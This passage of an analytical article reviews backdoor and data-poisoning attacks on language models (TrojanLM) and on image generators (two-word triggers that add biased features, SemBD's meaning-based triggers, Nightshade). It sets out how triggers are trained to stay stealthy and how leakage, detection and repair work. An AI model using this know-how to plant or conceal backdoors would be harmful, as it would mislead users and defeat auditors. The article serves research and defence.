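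| Task and model | Noun + verb, without one-word examples (%) | Noun + verb, with them (%) | Noun + adjective, without (%) | Noun + adjective, with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling comments, BERT | 43 | 6 | 44 | 6 |
| Labelling comments, XLNet | 80 | 2 | 77 | 1 |
| Continuing a text, GPT-2 | 55.2 | 8.9 | 65.7 | 4.0 |

Some of these errors would occur without any trigger word. The GPT-2 model with the noun-verb trigger produced toxic text for 4.2% of ordinary prompts, so one trigger word raised that rate by about five percentage points.

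The one-word examples also help determine what the model learned. In a comparison attack, Zhang and colleagues scattered the trigger words at random through the text. A single noun's success rate at making BERT call harmless comments toxic fell from 99.3% to 49.0%, while a noun-verb pair's fell only from 94.8% to 93.0%. The single-noun backdoor may have relied partly on the style of the generated sentences. A pair backdoor can't rely on style alone, because generated sentences with only one of the words kept their normal output in training.

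### What the human raters judged

Zhang and colleagues ran three studies with workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk. For 20 passages, 70 workers rated a sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for fit with the sentence before it. Sentences from TrojanLM's generator scored 3.84 for fluency and 3.54 for fit, compared with 3.77 and 2.98 for the sentences that came next in the source.

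The genuine next sentence scored only 2.98 for fit, so the raters had a loose idea of what fits and could easily have missed an awkward sentence. Their ratings therefore don't show that the generator writes better than people. The difficulty also depends on the words. "Doctor" and "reading" are much easier to work into a passage about eye damage than "frozen" and "forest".

Another 80 workers read either a comment or a question with its paragraph, and judged whether the added sentence would change their answer. They said it would in 16% of the comment cases and 21% of the question cases. An attacker wants these figures to be low, because if the sentence also changes a person's answer, it has altered the content, and the model's new answer may not be a mistake.

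In the remaining study, 55 workers checked the automatic toxicity labels on 40 model outputs. They judged the output toxic in 93% of the cases with a toxic label and only 2% of the others, so the success rates for text completion are probably about right.

Nobody had to find the inserted sentence, as a suspicious reader would try to. The "frozen light" sentence would look odd in a real article on eclipses.

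### A president with a red tie

In *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2025) used word pairs as triggers in image generators. Each trigger pairs a noun with a verb or adjective, and the backdoor adds a feature that the user did not ask for. With "president" and "writing" as the trigger, a prompt for a president writing a speech tends to produce a bald president in a red tie. The picture still fits the prompt, which doesn't specify hair or clothing.

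Here the trigger is the subject of the prompt. Braun and colleagues had to add "pillow" or "tobacco" to other people's prompts, but someone who wants a picture of a president writing types both trigger words anyway. Naseh and colleagues intend this because an attacker who wants to spread propaganda needs ordinary users to activate the backdoor.

In the poisoned pairs, the image shows the feature, but the caption, though true, doesn't mention it. The pairs used for training had passed a CLIP-score filter set at 0.3.

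If all the training examples contained both words, they would fit equally well with putting a red tie on every president, on everyone who writes, or only on presidents who write. Naseh and colleagues therefore added clean examples with only one of the words, as many for each word as there were poisoned pairs. An ordinary picture of a president who isn't writing is evidence that "president" alone should not produce the tie. They found that more clean examples substantially reduced the bias from single words. More poisoned pairs raised the bias for both complete and partial triggers, though more slowly for partial ones.

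### Both words, one word and neither

The main experiment used 300 prompts of varied length per condition and 20 pictures per prompt. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, labelled whether each picture showed the target. In a check on 500 pictures, its labels matched human judgments 97.6% of the time for skin colour and 90.4% for a top hat.

Each cell shows the percentage of pictures that contain the target, first for the attacked model and then for the clean one. The "one word" column shows the average of the results for each word used alone. The first three rows are from Stable Diffusion XL, and the others are from Stable Diffusion 2.

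| Trigger words | Target | Both words | One word | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | bald, with a red tie | 64.6 / 12.0 | 9.8 / 4.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Chinese, eating | old person | 68.8 / 43.9 | 36.2 / 27.6 | 14.1 / 12.2 |
| professor, cinematic | woman | 68.5 / 8.58 | 48.8 / 15.25 | 7.0 / 6.4 |
| president, writing | yellow wall | 50.2 / 13.5 | 21.65 / 19.9 | 6.8 / 6.8 |
| doctor, reading | dark-skinned doctor | 80.8 / 18.2 | 32.6 / 13.2 | 7.7 / 7.3 |
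| Einstein, writing | top hat | 47.4 / 6.9 | 9.9 / 6.6 | 4.5 / 3.5 |

The backdoor clearly worked in all six cases, but its results need to be compared with the clean model's. For "Chinese" and "eating", the clean model already drew an old person 43.9% of the time, so the attack added only about 25 points to reach 68.8%.

The rates also depend on how varied the prompts are. When Naseh and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from a single prompt in each category, about 94% showed the target on average. With varied prompts containing both words, the average was about 63%. They argue that a moderate rate suits the attacker, because users would notice a feature that appeared every time. This seems right for a red tie, which users would put down to chance if it appeared in two pictures out of three.

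On prompts with both words, the average CLIP scores of the attacked and clean models differed by at most 0.1, and typical scores were about 20 on the paper's scale. Naseh and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack is hard to detect. It at least suggests that the pictures still match the prompts, although the score was unlikely to reflect a tie that the prompt doesn't mention.

### Partial triggers that still work

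For "president" and "writing", the partial trigger more than doubled the target rate, but only from 4.4% to 9.8%. For "professor" and "cinematic", it raised the rate from 15.25% to 48.8%. With "professor" alone, the share of women rose from 14.7% in the clean model to 59.7% in the attacked one, and with "cinematic" alone, it rose from 15.8% to 37.9%.

This model probably didn't learn a combined trigger. The attack multiplied the odds of generating a woman (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by 8.6 for "professor" alone and by 3.3 for "cinematic" alone. If the words acted as independent triggers, using both would multiply the odds by about 28. The measured factor was 23, so combining the words added nothing beyond their separate effects.

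"Einstein" and "writing" passed the same check. Their separate factors, 1.8 and 1.2, would multiply to about 2.2, but the measured factor was 12, so that model did respond to the pair. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 wrote all the two-word test prompts, while real users wrote some of the one-word prompts. The clean-model figures should correct for much of this difference.

The leakage was greatest when the target was a person's age, sex or skin colour. In those three cases, one word alone raised the rate by 31% to 56% of the rise from both words together. For the red tie with baldness, the yellow wall and the top hat, the figure was 10% or less. Perhaps a generator attaches traits such as age and sex to the noun for the person, whatever the person is doing. Six cases are too few to be sure, and Naseh and colleagues leave the choice of trigger words to future work.

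They consider the leakage a limitation but mostly not a critical one. It can matter more for stealthiness than the success rate does, because partial triggers are much more common than complete ones. Suppose 1,000 prompts in a million mention a professor, ten of those also include "cinematic", and each prompt produces one picture. The ten complete triggers would produce about six extra women and the other 990 prompts about 446, so nearly all of the backdoor's effect would come from prompts with only one of the two words.

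Someone with a trusted copy of the model could detect such a shift quickly. For "professor", a tester would need only about 17 independent pictures from each model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For "president", where the target rose from 8.5% to 18.6%, they would need about 180. Both figures assume that the tester already knows which feature to count, which is the hard part. Few people would investigate an increase in women among professors, because it looks like a reasonable choice by the developer.

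### "I love diffusion"

Zhai and colleagues found the same leakage when they used the phrase "I love diffusion" as the trigger instead of the invisible characters in their main tests. Parts of the phrase activated the backdoor until the researchers added a training penalty for this.

The penalty also covered captions that contained the whole phrase anywhere except at the beginning, so the target patch appeared only when the prompt began with the whole phrase. SemBD, an attack that uses meanings as triggers, similarly penalises responses to incomplete meanings.

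The position rule makes accidental triggering even rarer, since a user who ends a prompt with the phrase gets an ordinary picture. Position also affects how well further training removes a backdoor. In a separate test, Zhai and colleagues took a model with a patch backdoor and trained it further on clean pictures. The backdoor disappeared quickly when they put the trigger at the start of the captions, where it had been during the attack. It weakened only gradually when they put the trigger at random positions, and it stayed largely intact when they left the trigger out.

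For the fragments, however, Zhai and colleagues show only sample pictures and give no rate. A few clean samples can't rule out moderate leakage. Naseh and colleagues' model drew the bald president with a red tie in 18.6% of pictures prompted with "president" alone. At that rate, four pictures would all look normal 44% of the time.

### How many pairs a defender must test

The figure of about 50 million pairs for a vocabulary of 10,000 words comes from the formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Each of the *n* words can join any of the others, and dividing by two avoids counting "president, writing" and "writing, president" separately:

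10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

At 20 pictures per pair and one second per picture, a single machine would need almost 32 years to test every pair from a list of 10,000 words. Testing the words one at a time would take a little over two days. For triggers of three words, there are about 167 billion combinations.

Naseh and colleagues call it infeasible to test every combination, which is fair if each prompt tests only one pair. But a prompt with 20 words from the vocabulary covers 190 pairs, so in principle about 263,000 prompts could cover them all, which would take the same machine two months. In practice, some pairs would repeat across prompts, so more prompts would be needed, and the 18 irrelevant words in each might weaken the trigger.

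A better shortcut is to use leakage. A defender could test single words first, keep the 100 that change the pictures most compared with a clean model, and then test the 4,950 pairs among them. The search can still work if only one of the two words leaks. "Writing" alone produced the bald president in only 1.0% of pictures, but "president" would stand out, and the defender could then try it with each of the other 9,999 words.

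The clean one-word examples therefore help an attacker both by preventing accidental triggering and by removing the signal that a word-by-word search relies on. Zhang and colleagues point out that after negative training, defenders can no longer identify individual trigger words from the rate of toxic output.

A defence does not need to search for the trigger words if it starts with a prompt that contains them. *AutoDebias* (2026) presents a benchmark of 17 two-word backdoors, including ones where "president" and "writing" together produce a bald head or a red tie. A vision-language model examines pictures generated from a prompt and lists features that keep appearing although the prompt does not mention them. Further training then steers the generator towards alternatives. At the best setting, detection reached an F1 score of 88.7% (a measure that falls with both missed biases and false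 alarms), and the target feature remained in 20.4% of pictures after the further training. A stricter threshold for classing a feature as a bias missed small details such as red glasses, and at the strictest setting the target feature remained in 62.1% of pictures.

These results are good for a defender who already has a suspicious prompt. The test prompts, such as "A president writing a letter", contained both trigger words, and the researchers told the vision-language model that the pictures must contain biases. The benchmark does not measure how well a defender can find the word pair in the first place.

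### How often two words meet

The chance that two words appear in the same prompt equals P(A) × P(B) only if the words occur independently. If "doctor" appeared in one prompt in 500 and "stethoscope" in one in 10,000, independence would put them together in one prompt in five million, or twice a day on a service that handles ten million prompts daily.

But people mention stethoscopes because they are describing doctors. The general formula replaces the second factor with P(B given A), the chance of the second word in prompts that contain the first. If one "doctor" prompt in 50 mentions a stethoscope, the pair appears in one prompt in 25,000, or 400 times a day. That is 200 times as often as independence predicts, although each word is as common as before.

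Words that belong to different kinds of prompt meet less often than independence predicts.

Naseh and colleagues counted how often their word pairs appeared in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned pictures. "Chinese" and "eating" appeared together in 1,873 captions, "president" and "writing" in 1,005, "doctor" and "reading" in 791, "Einstein" and "writing" in 88, and "professor" and "cinematic" in seven. "President" and "writing" therefore appeared together in about 2.5 of every million captions. At that rate, the 1.8 million unique prompts in DiffusionDB would contain four or five examples.

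This fits what the researchers found when they looked for real user prompts containing both trigger words. There were too few, so they had GPT-4 write them. The shortage also weakens the suggestion in their abstract that an attacker could rely on common word sequences, at least for these pairs. Captions are only a rough guide to prompts, but if the words appeared together as often in prompts as in captions, even a service with ten million prompts a day would receive only about 25 a day containing "president" and "writing", and about one every six days containing "professor" and "cinematic".

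A rare word pair is also easier to spot in the training data, if the defender counts word pairs. Only one of the 1,005 captions with "president" and "writing" belonged to a picture with the bald head and red tie. Naseh and colleagues used 400 poisoned samples. If an attacker had added that many to LAION-400M, they would make up 28% of the captions with "president" and "writing". For "professor" and "cinematic", they would make up 98%.

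## Triggers defined by meaning rather than wording: SemBD

Naseh and colleagues' triggers depend on particular words, so a prompt for a president "drafting" a speech may not activate a backdoor that requires the word "writing". In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a meaning as the trigger instead. Their attack, SemBD, responds to a scene with a particular subject, action, object and place. In their main example, a cat chases a butterfly in a yard. "In the yard, the cat ran after a butterfly" and "The feline in the garden chased the butterfly" express the same trigger, although "butterfly" is the only noun or verb they share.

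Chen and colleagues believe SemBD is the first semantic backdoor for text-to-image models. The idea is older in language models, where *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) traces it to a 2020 attack whose triggers were the concepts of Asian ethnicity and the waitress profession. Each of those triggers was a single broad concept, like the topics Das and colleagues tested. SemBD's trigger is closer to a combined-word trigger, but it combines ideas instead of words.

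### A region instead of a point

The text encoder gives every prompt a position in embedding space. (It produces one embedding per token, but a single point per prompt is enough to explain the idea.) Paraphrases lie close together there, so an attacker can aim at the whole neighbourhood instead of one sentence. The simplest such region is a ball. It contains every prompt whose embedding **e** lies within a distance *r* of a centre **c**:

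‖**e** − **c**‖ ≤ *r*

Chen and colleagues trained the model on eleven paraphrases of the scene and let it generalise the trigger region from them, without choosing a centre or radius. With only one sentence, the model could learn to respond to an accidental feature, such as the word "kitty" or the passive voice. Paraphrases with different verbs and word orders share fewer such features, so their meaning is the main thing they have in common. In the experiments, the attack's success rate was low or unstable with a few paraphrases and close to 100% with more.

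Every training paraphrase contains "butterfly", though, so the backdoor may depend partly on that word. One sample prompt suggests otherwise, since it replaces "cat" and "butterfly" with emoji and still activates the backdoor. A stronger test would keep the words and change the meaning. If "a butterfly chased the cat in the yard" also activated the backdoor, the model would be responding to which ideas appear together, not to who chases whom. Chen and colleagues do not list such a prompt among their test categories.

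### Redirecting the prompt inside the denoiser

The prompt influences the picture through the denoiser's cross-attention layers. Two matrices in each layer turn the prompt's embeddings into "keys" and "values". The keys determine how strongly each word affects each part of the picture, and the values determine what the word contributes.

SemBD changes only these matrices. Training pushes the keys and values for a paraphrase of the trigger towards those that an unmodified copy of the model produces for the target sentence. The rest of the denoiser then receives nearly the same information as it would if the user had asked for the target. For example, a prompt about the cat and the butterfly can produce an image of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars.

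The technique comes from harmless model editing. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) changed the same matrices so that, for example, "a dog" would produce a green dog. The edit should also affect "a puppy" but not "a cat". Across 104 edits, the changes carried over to related prompts 69% of the time. The share of neighbouring prompts, such as "a cat", that still gave the right picture fell from 90% to 68%. A stronger penalty on changes to the matrices kept more neighbouring prompts correct but made the edits carry over less well to related ones.

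Chen and colleagues use the same kind of bound that applies to synonyms to explain why paraphrases behave alike. Prompts with nearly the same embedding must get nearly the same keys and values, whether or not they mean the same thing. If "a dog in the yard chased a butterfly" lies as close to the trigger as a real paraphrase does, the backdoor will respond to it in much the same way. SemBD leaves the text encoder unchanged, so it can only separate meanings that the encoder already places apart.

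### How they measured 100%

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 100 new paraphrases written by OpenAI's GPT-5 (an earlier version of the paper names GPT-4). The reported success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 100%. Over six training runs with different random seeds, the average was 99.95%, and on the larger SDXL it was 99.82%. They also tried five trigger-target pairs, which cover four different scenes because two pairs share a trigger. The lowest rate for any pair on either model was 98.96%.

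The paper does not specify who or what judged whether a picture showed the target. Its CLIP scores partly make up for this. On triggered prompts, the backdoored Stable Diffusion model's pictures scored 28.16, compared with 9.63 for the clean model. The clean model scored 26.44 on ordinary prompts, so the triggered pictures apparently matched the target about as well as ordinary pictures match their captions. The clean-model baseline also rules out the main objection to SG-LSBA's results, because nothing in a request for a cat would lead a clean model to draw an astronaut.

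The backdoor survived further training on captioned Pokémon pictures, with its success rate staying above 90%. Those captions are unlikely to describe the trigger scene, though, and Zhai and colleagues' backdoor also largely survived clean training that left out its trigger. Pruning, which deletes some of the model's weights, removed SemBD completely at a ratio of one half, but it roughly doubled the Fréchet Inception Distance, from 23.83 to 47.53.

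Chen and colleagues report that existing input detectors generally did poorly at separating SemBD's triggered prompts from clean ones. Li and colleagues tested their newer detector on five attacks, not including SemBD.

### The penalty for incomplete scenes

Like the two-word backdoors, SemBD needed extra training to stop parts of the trigger from working alone. Chen and colleagues cut the trigger sentences into fragments, such as "the cat ran" and "chased a little butterfly", and penalized any change to the keys and values of these fragments.

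The table shows the attack success rate and the false trigger rate on fragments, both in per cent, as the penalty grows. Penalty strength is relative to the strongest penalty tested.

| Penalty strength | SD 1.5: success | SD 1.5: false triggers | SDXL: success | SDXL: false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 77.78 | 100 | 80.85 |
| 10% | 100 | 27.93 | 100 | 29.79 |
| 30% | 100 | 12.16 | 100 | 13.98 |
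| 50% | 100 | 3.04 | 100 | 5.72 |
| 70% | 94.04 | 1.22 | 94.90 | 3.65 |
| 90% | 98.00 | 1.22 | 72.56 | 10.33 |
| 100% | 95.86 | 0.30 | 84.74 | 10.03 |

Without the penalty, about four in five fragments activated the backdoor. The 100% success rate in the first row therefore does not show that the model had learned the scene. A medium penalty removed most of the false triggers without lowering the success rate, but the test used the same fragments as the training. The low rates show that the model learned those examples, but they may not carry over to other incomplete prompts.

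Too strong a penalty lowers success because a complete scene and a nearly complete one have similar embeddings. The same matrices have to redirect the first and leave the second alone. A one-number version of the problem shows the conflict. Let a complete scene have the value 1 and a nearly complete one 0.8, and let the edit multiply each by *w*. An output of 0 means the ordinary picture and 1 means the target. Training then minimises

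(*w* − 1)² + λ(0.8*w*)²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The solution is *w* = 1 / (1 + 0.64λ). Suppose the target appears whenever the output exceeds 0.7:

- With λ = 0, the outputs are 1 and 0.8, so both prompts activate the backdoor.
- With λ = 0.5, they are 0.76 and 0.61, so only the complete scene does.
- With λ = 1, they are 0.61 and 0.49, so neither does.

Real embeddings have many dimensions, which makes the two prompts easier to separate. Attack success never fell far on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it fell more on SDXL. The sketch does not explain why SDXL's false trigger rate rose again under the strongest penalties. If each row comes from a single training run, some of the variation may be chance.

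### Scenes with one element missing or changed

A separate specificity test used whole sentences instead of fragments. With the penalty in place, prompts close in meaning to the trigger, such as "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly", activated the backdoor in 6.2% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 8.0% on SDXL. Unrelated prompts, such as one about people watching a kite on a beach, never activated it.

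Prompts with one element missing were a bigger problem. How often they produced the target depended on which element was missing, and the rate reached 17.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 37.8% on SDXL. SDXL's false trigger rate on the training fragments was only 5.72% at the medium penalty, so the fragment test overstated how selective the backdoor was.

Perhaps changing an element of the trigger is more likely to move a prompt out of the region than omitting one, because "dog" conflicts with the trigger while a sentence that doesn't mention the yard is compatible with it. One example without a place, "That kitty quickly pursued the butterfly", means almost the same as the complete trigger, since a cat chasing a butterfly is probably outdoors.

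Some of the other categories are easier than their names suggest, because some of their prompts lack two elements of the trigger instead of one. The examples for a missing subject include "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off", which lacks the chase as well as the cat. The examples for a missing object include "That kitty moved across the yard", which also has no chase. Such prompts should produce fewer false triggers than prompts missing only one element.

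### How often ordinary users would describe the scene

The elements of a natural scene tend to occur together, as associated words do, so the complete scene is more common than the product of its elements' four separate probabilities. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 mentions both a cat and a butterfly, a tenth of those describe a chase, and a third name a yard or garden, whether or not they describe a chase. A service that handles ten million prompts a day would then receive 500 with both animals, and about 17 of those would contain the complete scene.

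About 183 other prompts a day would lack only the chase or only the place. If they all activated the backdoor at the highest rates measured for prompts with a missing element, they would add about 33 activations a day on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 69 on SDXL. Even at a quarter of SDXL's highest rate, incomplete scenes would cause as many accidental activations as complete ones.

Much also depends on the scene. Chen and colleagues' other triggers include two ordinary subjects for a picture, a man on the street holding an umbrella and a bird sitting on a branch in a tree. Requiring all four elements of the bird scene barely restricts anything, because a branch suggests a tree and a bird on a branch is usually sitting.

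Real prompt logs could replace these guesses. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) studied everyday product phrases that make Stable Diffusion reproduce parts of its training pictures. They counted how often such phrases occur in 7.13 million Midjourney prompts and 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts. Counting exact phrases would miss most paraphrases of a scene, so a researcher could instead compute embeddings for the same prompts, select those closest to the trigger and run them through the backdoored model. This would measure accidental activation directly, including activation by incomplete scenes.

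### Prompts written by a model

The same logs would provide a more realistic test of success. The trigger sentences used in training have eight to ten words, and the sample test prompts are short sentences of the same kind. Their length is realistic, since *DiffusionDB* found that prompts of about 6 to 12 tokens were the most common, but real prompts vary much more in length. *PromptMap* (2025) found that its own synthetic prompts averaged 17.2 tokens with a standard deviation of 3.7, while the human prompts in DiffusionDB averaged 38.0 with a standard deviation of 22.3.

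Many users also don't write their prompts as sentences. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* found that people on the site CivitAI preferred lists of attributes, such as "masterpiece" and "best quality", to sentence-like descriptions. In *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, the words "detailed" and "artstation" (an art website) each appeared in hundreds of thousands of Stable Diffusion prompts. A real user's prompt for the trigger scene might therefore be "cat chasing butterfly, garden, oil painting, highly detailed, artstation".

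Language models are imperfect stand-ins for users in other tasks too. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulated users on coding and writing and found large differences between them and real people.

The 100 test prompts are good evidence that SemBD recognises new paraphrases in plain sentences, but weak evidence that it would succeed every time on prompts from the public. Extra style words could push a prompt out of the trigger region, which would lower both the success rate and the number of accidental activations. They might make little difference if the cat, the butterfly and the chase still dominate the embedding. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by adding common style words to their 100 test prompts and to the incomplete ones.

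## Side effects on prompts close to the trigger

SemBD needed a penalty on prompts that nearly match the trigger because training a model to respond to one prompt also changes how it responds to similar ones. Some of those prompts may start to produce the target, and others may stop producing what the user asked for. Either effect can reveal the backdoor to people who never type the trigger.

### Why the change spreads

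A neural network has no separate store for each word. All words pass through the same weights, so an adjustment made for one word affects others. Take again the simple model in which a word's score is the dot product of the weights **w** and the word's embedding. A training step that raises the score of a word with embedding **a** adds a small multiple η of that embedding to the weights:

**w** → **w** + η**a**

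The score of another word, with embedding **b**, then changes by η(**a** · **b**). Let "coffee" again be (3, 4), "cup" (4, 3) and "glacier" (−4, 3). A step that raises the score of "coffee" by 1 also raises the score of "cup" by 0.96 and does not change the score of "glacier".

Deep networks are more complicated but show a similar tendency. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019) calls a model locally elastic if training on one example changes its predictions a lot for similar inputs and only a little for dissimilar ones. *Envisioning Future Deep Learning Theories* (2021) attributes this to shared pathways. For example, tigers and leopards activate many of the same internal features, so changing those features for one animal also affects the other.

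A backdoor can spread to fewer nearby prompts than expected. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examined a language model whose trigger was a citation of one section of an internet standard. The researchers expected any technical authority followed by a section number to activate the backdoor. They tested 42 openings, including the trigger itself, and found that the model had learned a more specific pattern.

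### A backdoor for cats that reached trucks

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, measured these side effects in an image generator. Their trigger was an ordinary request, "a photo of a cat", and their targets were four hateful memes, including Pepe the Frog and an antisemitic caricature. In the main experiments, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 20 variants of one meme, each captioned with the trigger. They then generated 100 pictures for each of four prompts, which asked for photos of a cat, a dog, an airplane and a truck. With the caricature as the target, all four prompts produced pictures that resembled it.

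The researchers suspected that the spread followed conceptual similarity, which they measured by comparing pictures instead of words. They used the clean model to generate 100 pictures for each of two prompts, turned the pictures into embeddings with BLIP, a model that links images and text, and calculated the average cosine similarity between the two sets. "Truck" was the least similar to "cat", but still scored 60.49%. With either "cat" or "dog" as the trigger, the pictures for words less similar to the trigger always resembled the meme less.

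This pattern is based on only three untargeted words, and even pictures unaffected by the backdoor probably score high on similarity to the caricature. When the researchers later repaired the response to "dog", its pictures looked like dogs again, but their reported similarity to the caricature had fallen by only 10.92%. "Dog" had scored 80.16% in another poisoned model, so if the two models are comparable, an ordinary photo of a dog scores around 70%. Cats may also resemble a cartoon face more than trucks do, even in a clean model. Subtracting the clean model's score for each prompt would have separated the backdoor's spread from this ordinary resemblance.

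The basic attack also trained the model only on memes, and every training caption and test prompt began with "a photo of a". The model may have partly learned to draw the meme whenever a prompt began that way, regardless of the noun.

The damage was large enough for a routine quality test to detect. On 2,000 captions from the COCO photo collection, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) rose from 40.40 for the clean model to 91.85 with the caricature as the target. None of Zhai and colleagues' backdoors came close to that. The damage grew with the number of poisoned pictures, from an FID of 46.80 with five to 160.26 with 50, according to Wu and colleagues.

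### What containing the spread costs

Adding one correctly captioned photo of a dog to the training data removed most of the damage. The prompt "dog" produced dogs again, and "airplane" and "truck" also recovered, while "cat" still produced the meme. FID fell to 49.38, reversing about 83% of the increase.

The repair also weakened the backdoor. Similarity to the caricature fell by 10.92% for "dog", but it also fell by 5.39% for the trigger, "cat", because the correction spreads between neighbouring prompts as the poisoning does. An attacker therefore loses some success on the trigger for each nearby prompt that the training protects.

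The clean example has to be close to the trigger. When Wu and colleagues used ten pictures of a cartoon automobile instead, "dog" still produced the caricature. This is better evidence for the role of similarity than the ranking of three words. The automobile captions also began "a photo of a", so they should have helped if the model had only learned to respond to that opening.

The experiments also included triggers that already described the target. With five poisoned pictures, "cartoon frog" reached 84.86% similarity to Pepe the Frog, compared with 49.32% for "dog". Using fewer poisoned pictures reduced the general damage, and the FID for the caricature was only 44.23 here. But the attacker cannot choose such a trigger freely, and prompts for other cartoon subjects still picked up features such as the frog's red lips. Comparing the two similarity scores is also unfair without a clean-model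 baseline, since any cartoon frog looks more like Pepe than a photo of a dog does.

### Rings of related words

*Nightshade* measured a similar spread in 2023 and treated it as an advantage. The paper presents a tool for artists who want to deter companies from training on their work without permission. If poisoning "dog" affected only prompts containing that word, users could avoid the damage by typing "big puppy".

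The researchers grouped 2,000 concepts by the distance between their text embeddings and that of the poisoned concept. For Stable Diffusion XL, the table gives the average percentage of pictures in which a CLIP classifier did not recognise the requested concept. This percentage was below 8% for clean models.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
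| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85 | 96 | 97 |
| up to 3 | 5 | 76 | 94 | 96 |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69 | 79 | 88 |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22 | 36 | 55 |
| over 9 | 1,929 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Increasing the number of poisoned pictures from 100 to 300 raised the failure rate for the poisoned concept by only 12 percentage points. But the combined damage to the 70 concepts within a distance of 9 grew from the equivalent of about 24 complete failures to about 45, mostly among the most distant of those concepts. An attacker who adds poisoned data to make a trigger more reliable may therefore improve it only slightly while affecting many more neighbouring concepts.

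Embedding distance doesn't predict all of the spread. Poisoning "fantasy art" also affected "a dragon", which is far from it in the text encoder but which people associate with it. It also affected paintings "by Michael Whelan", a fantasy artist. In a larger test with 195 artists, the researchers poisoned the styles the artists were known for. With 200 poisoned pictures per style, prompts that gave only an artist's name failed at least 91% of the time. Such cases could easily go unnoticed in the 5% average for distant concepts, because ten complete failures among 1,929 concepts would raise it by only half a point.

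The damage from independent attacks on the same model adds up. Poisoning 250 concepts in one model raised its FID from 15.0 to 39.6 and visibly worsened images even for the prompt "a person". An attacker who plants many triggers in one model may face a milder version of this problem.

These figures count how often the model failed to draw the requested concept, not how often it drew a specific target. *Nightshade* also changes the meaning of an ordinary word, while many backdoors leave the rest of the prompt intact. The distance from the trigger at which a backdoor starts to affect other prompts could therefore be quite different. With its penalty on fragments, SemBD seldom responded to prompts with a similar meaning.

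### Damage around the target

For prompts close to the target, the problem is instead that people who openly ask for the target may no longer get it. In Chen and Zhu's example, a request for a black-and-white cat produced one in colour. The trigger in that text-encoder backdoor was a single character, so the affected prompts were not close to the trigger in meaning.

Their explanation starts with the drift of a prompt *x*, the difference between its embeddings in the backdoored and clean encoders:

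Δ*f*(*x*) = *f*_backdoored(*x*) − *f*_clean(*x*)

Training pulls triggered prompts towards the target's embedding and at the same time penalises changes to clean prompts. According to Chen and Zhu, the target itself therefore moves little, but the space around it has to deform to accommodate the triggered prompts. For a prompt a small step δ away from the target *x*₀, the drift is approximately

Δ*f*(*x*₀ + δ) ≈ Δ*f*(*x*₀) + *J*δ

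The Jacobian *J* is a matrix that gives the rate at which the drift changes in each direction. If the target hardly moves, the second term dominates. Suppose *J* multiplies steps in one direction by 0.5 and steps in another by 0.02. A prompt 0.2 away from the target then drifts by 0.1 in the first case and by only 0.004 in the second. Prompts that differ from the target mainly in the first, more sensitive direction shift together.

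To test this, Chen and Zhu made small changes to prompts, such as replacing "grayscale photo" with "monochrome photo". They divided the change in drift by the distance between the clean embeddings. This ratio was higher for black-and-white prompts than for neutral ones, and more of the variation lay along two directions. Both results fit the explanation, but the formula alone does not establish it, because it describes any smooth change over a short enough distance. The formula also does not explain why the drift fades farther from the target.

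They measured the damage in two ways. The Semantic Drift Score compares the embeddings directly:

SDS(*x*) = 1 − cos(*f*_clean(*x*), *f*_backdoored(*x*))

A score of 0 means no change in direction. For the other measure, the clean and backdoored generators each generate an image from the same prompt and the same random noise, and an unaltered CLIP model scores how well each image matches the prompt.

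| Target | Average drift near the target, relative to neutral prompts | Change in CLIP score near the target, compared with neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 times | clear fall (*p* < 0.001) |
| Blurry style | 3.17 times | – |
| Dog | 1.50 times | no detectable difference (*p* = 0.83) |

For some black-and-white prompts, the CLIP score fell by 0.10, about a third of its usual value. In Struppek and colleagues' own test on general prompts, it fell by only about 0.02.

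The dog backdoor, which targets an object, seems to have done little visible damage. Chen and Zhu argue that it still caused serious failures for the worst-affected prompts, but their figures hardly support this. At the worst 5%, the score fell by 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones, and at the worst 1%, the unrelated prompts did slightly worse. A style affects the whole picture and combines with almost any subject, so a backdoor that targets one can damage more neighbouring prompts. *Nightshade* likewise found styles easier to corrupt than objects, at least with simple mislabelled pictures.

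Side effects also depend on which part of the model the backdoor changes. Chen and Zhu tested Huang and colleagues' method, which trains the embedding of one placeholder token and freezes the rest of the encoder, and found that outputs for black-and-white prompts without the token hardly changed. Most of the spread therefore seems to come from changing the shared layers. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, IBA, which attacks the text encoder, degraded images even on general prompts. Its FID was 48.70, about twice that of SemBD, which leaves the encoder unchanged.

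### The distance from trigger to target

Research on concept erasure, which removes unwanted subjects from image generators, suggests that the choice of target also affects prompts close to the trigger. Many erasure methods redirect a word to something harmless, much as a backdoor redirects a trigger to its target. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tried different replacements for the same word and counted how often the edited model could still draw each of 25 objects, using 500 pictures per object.

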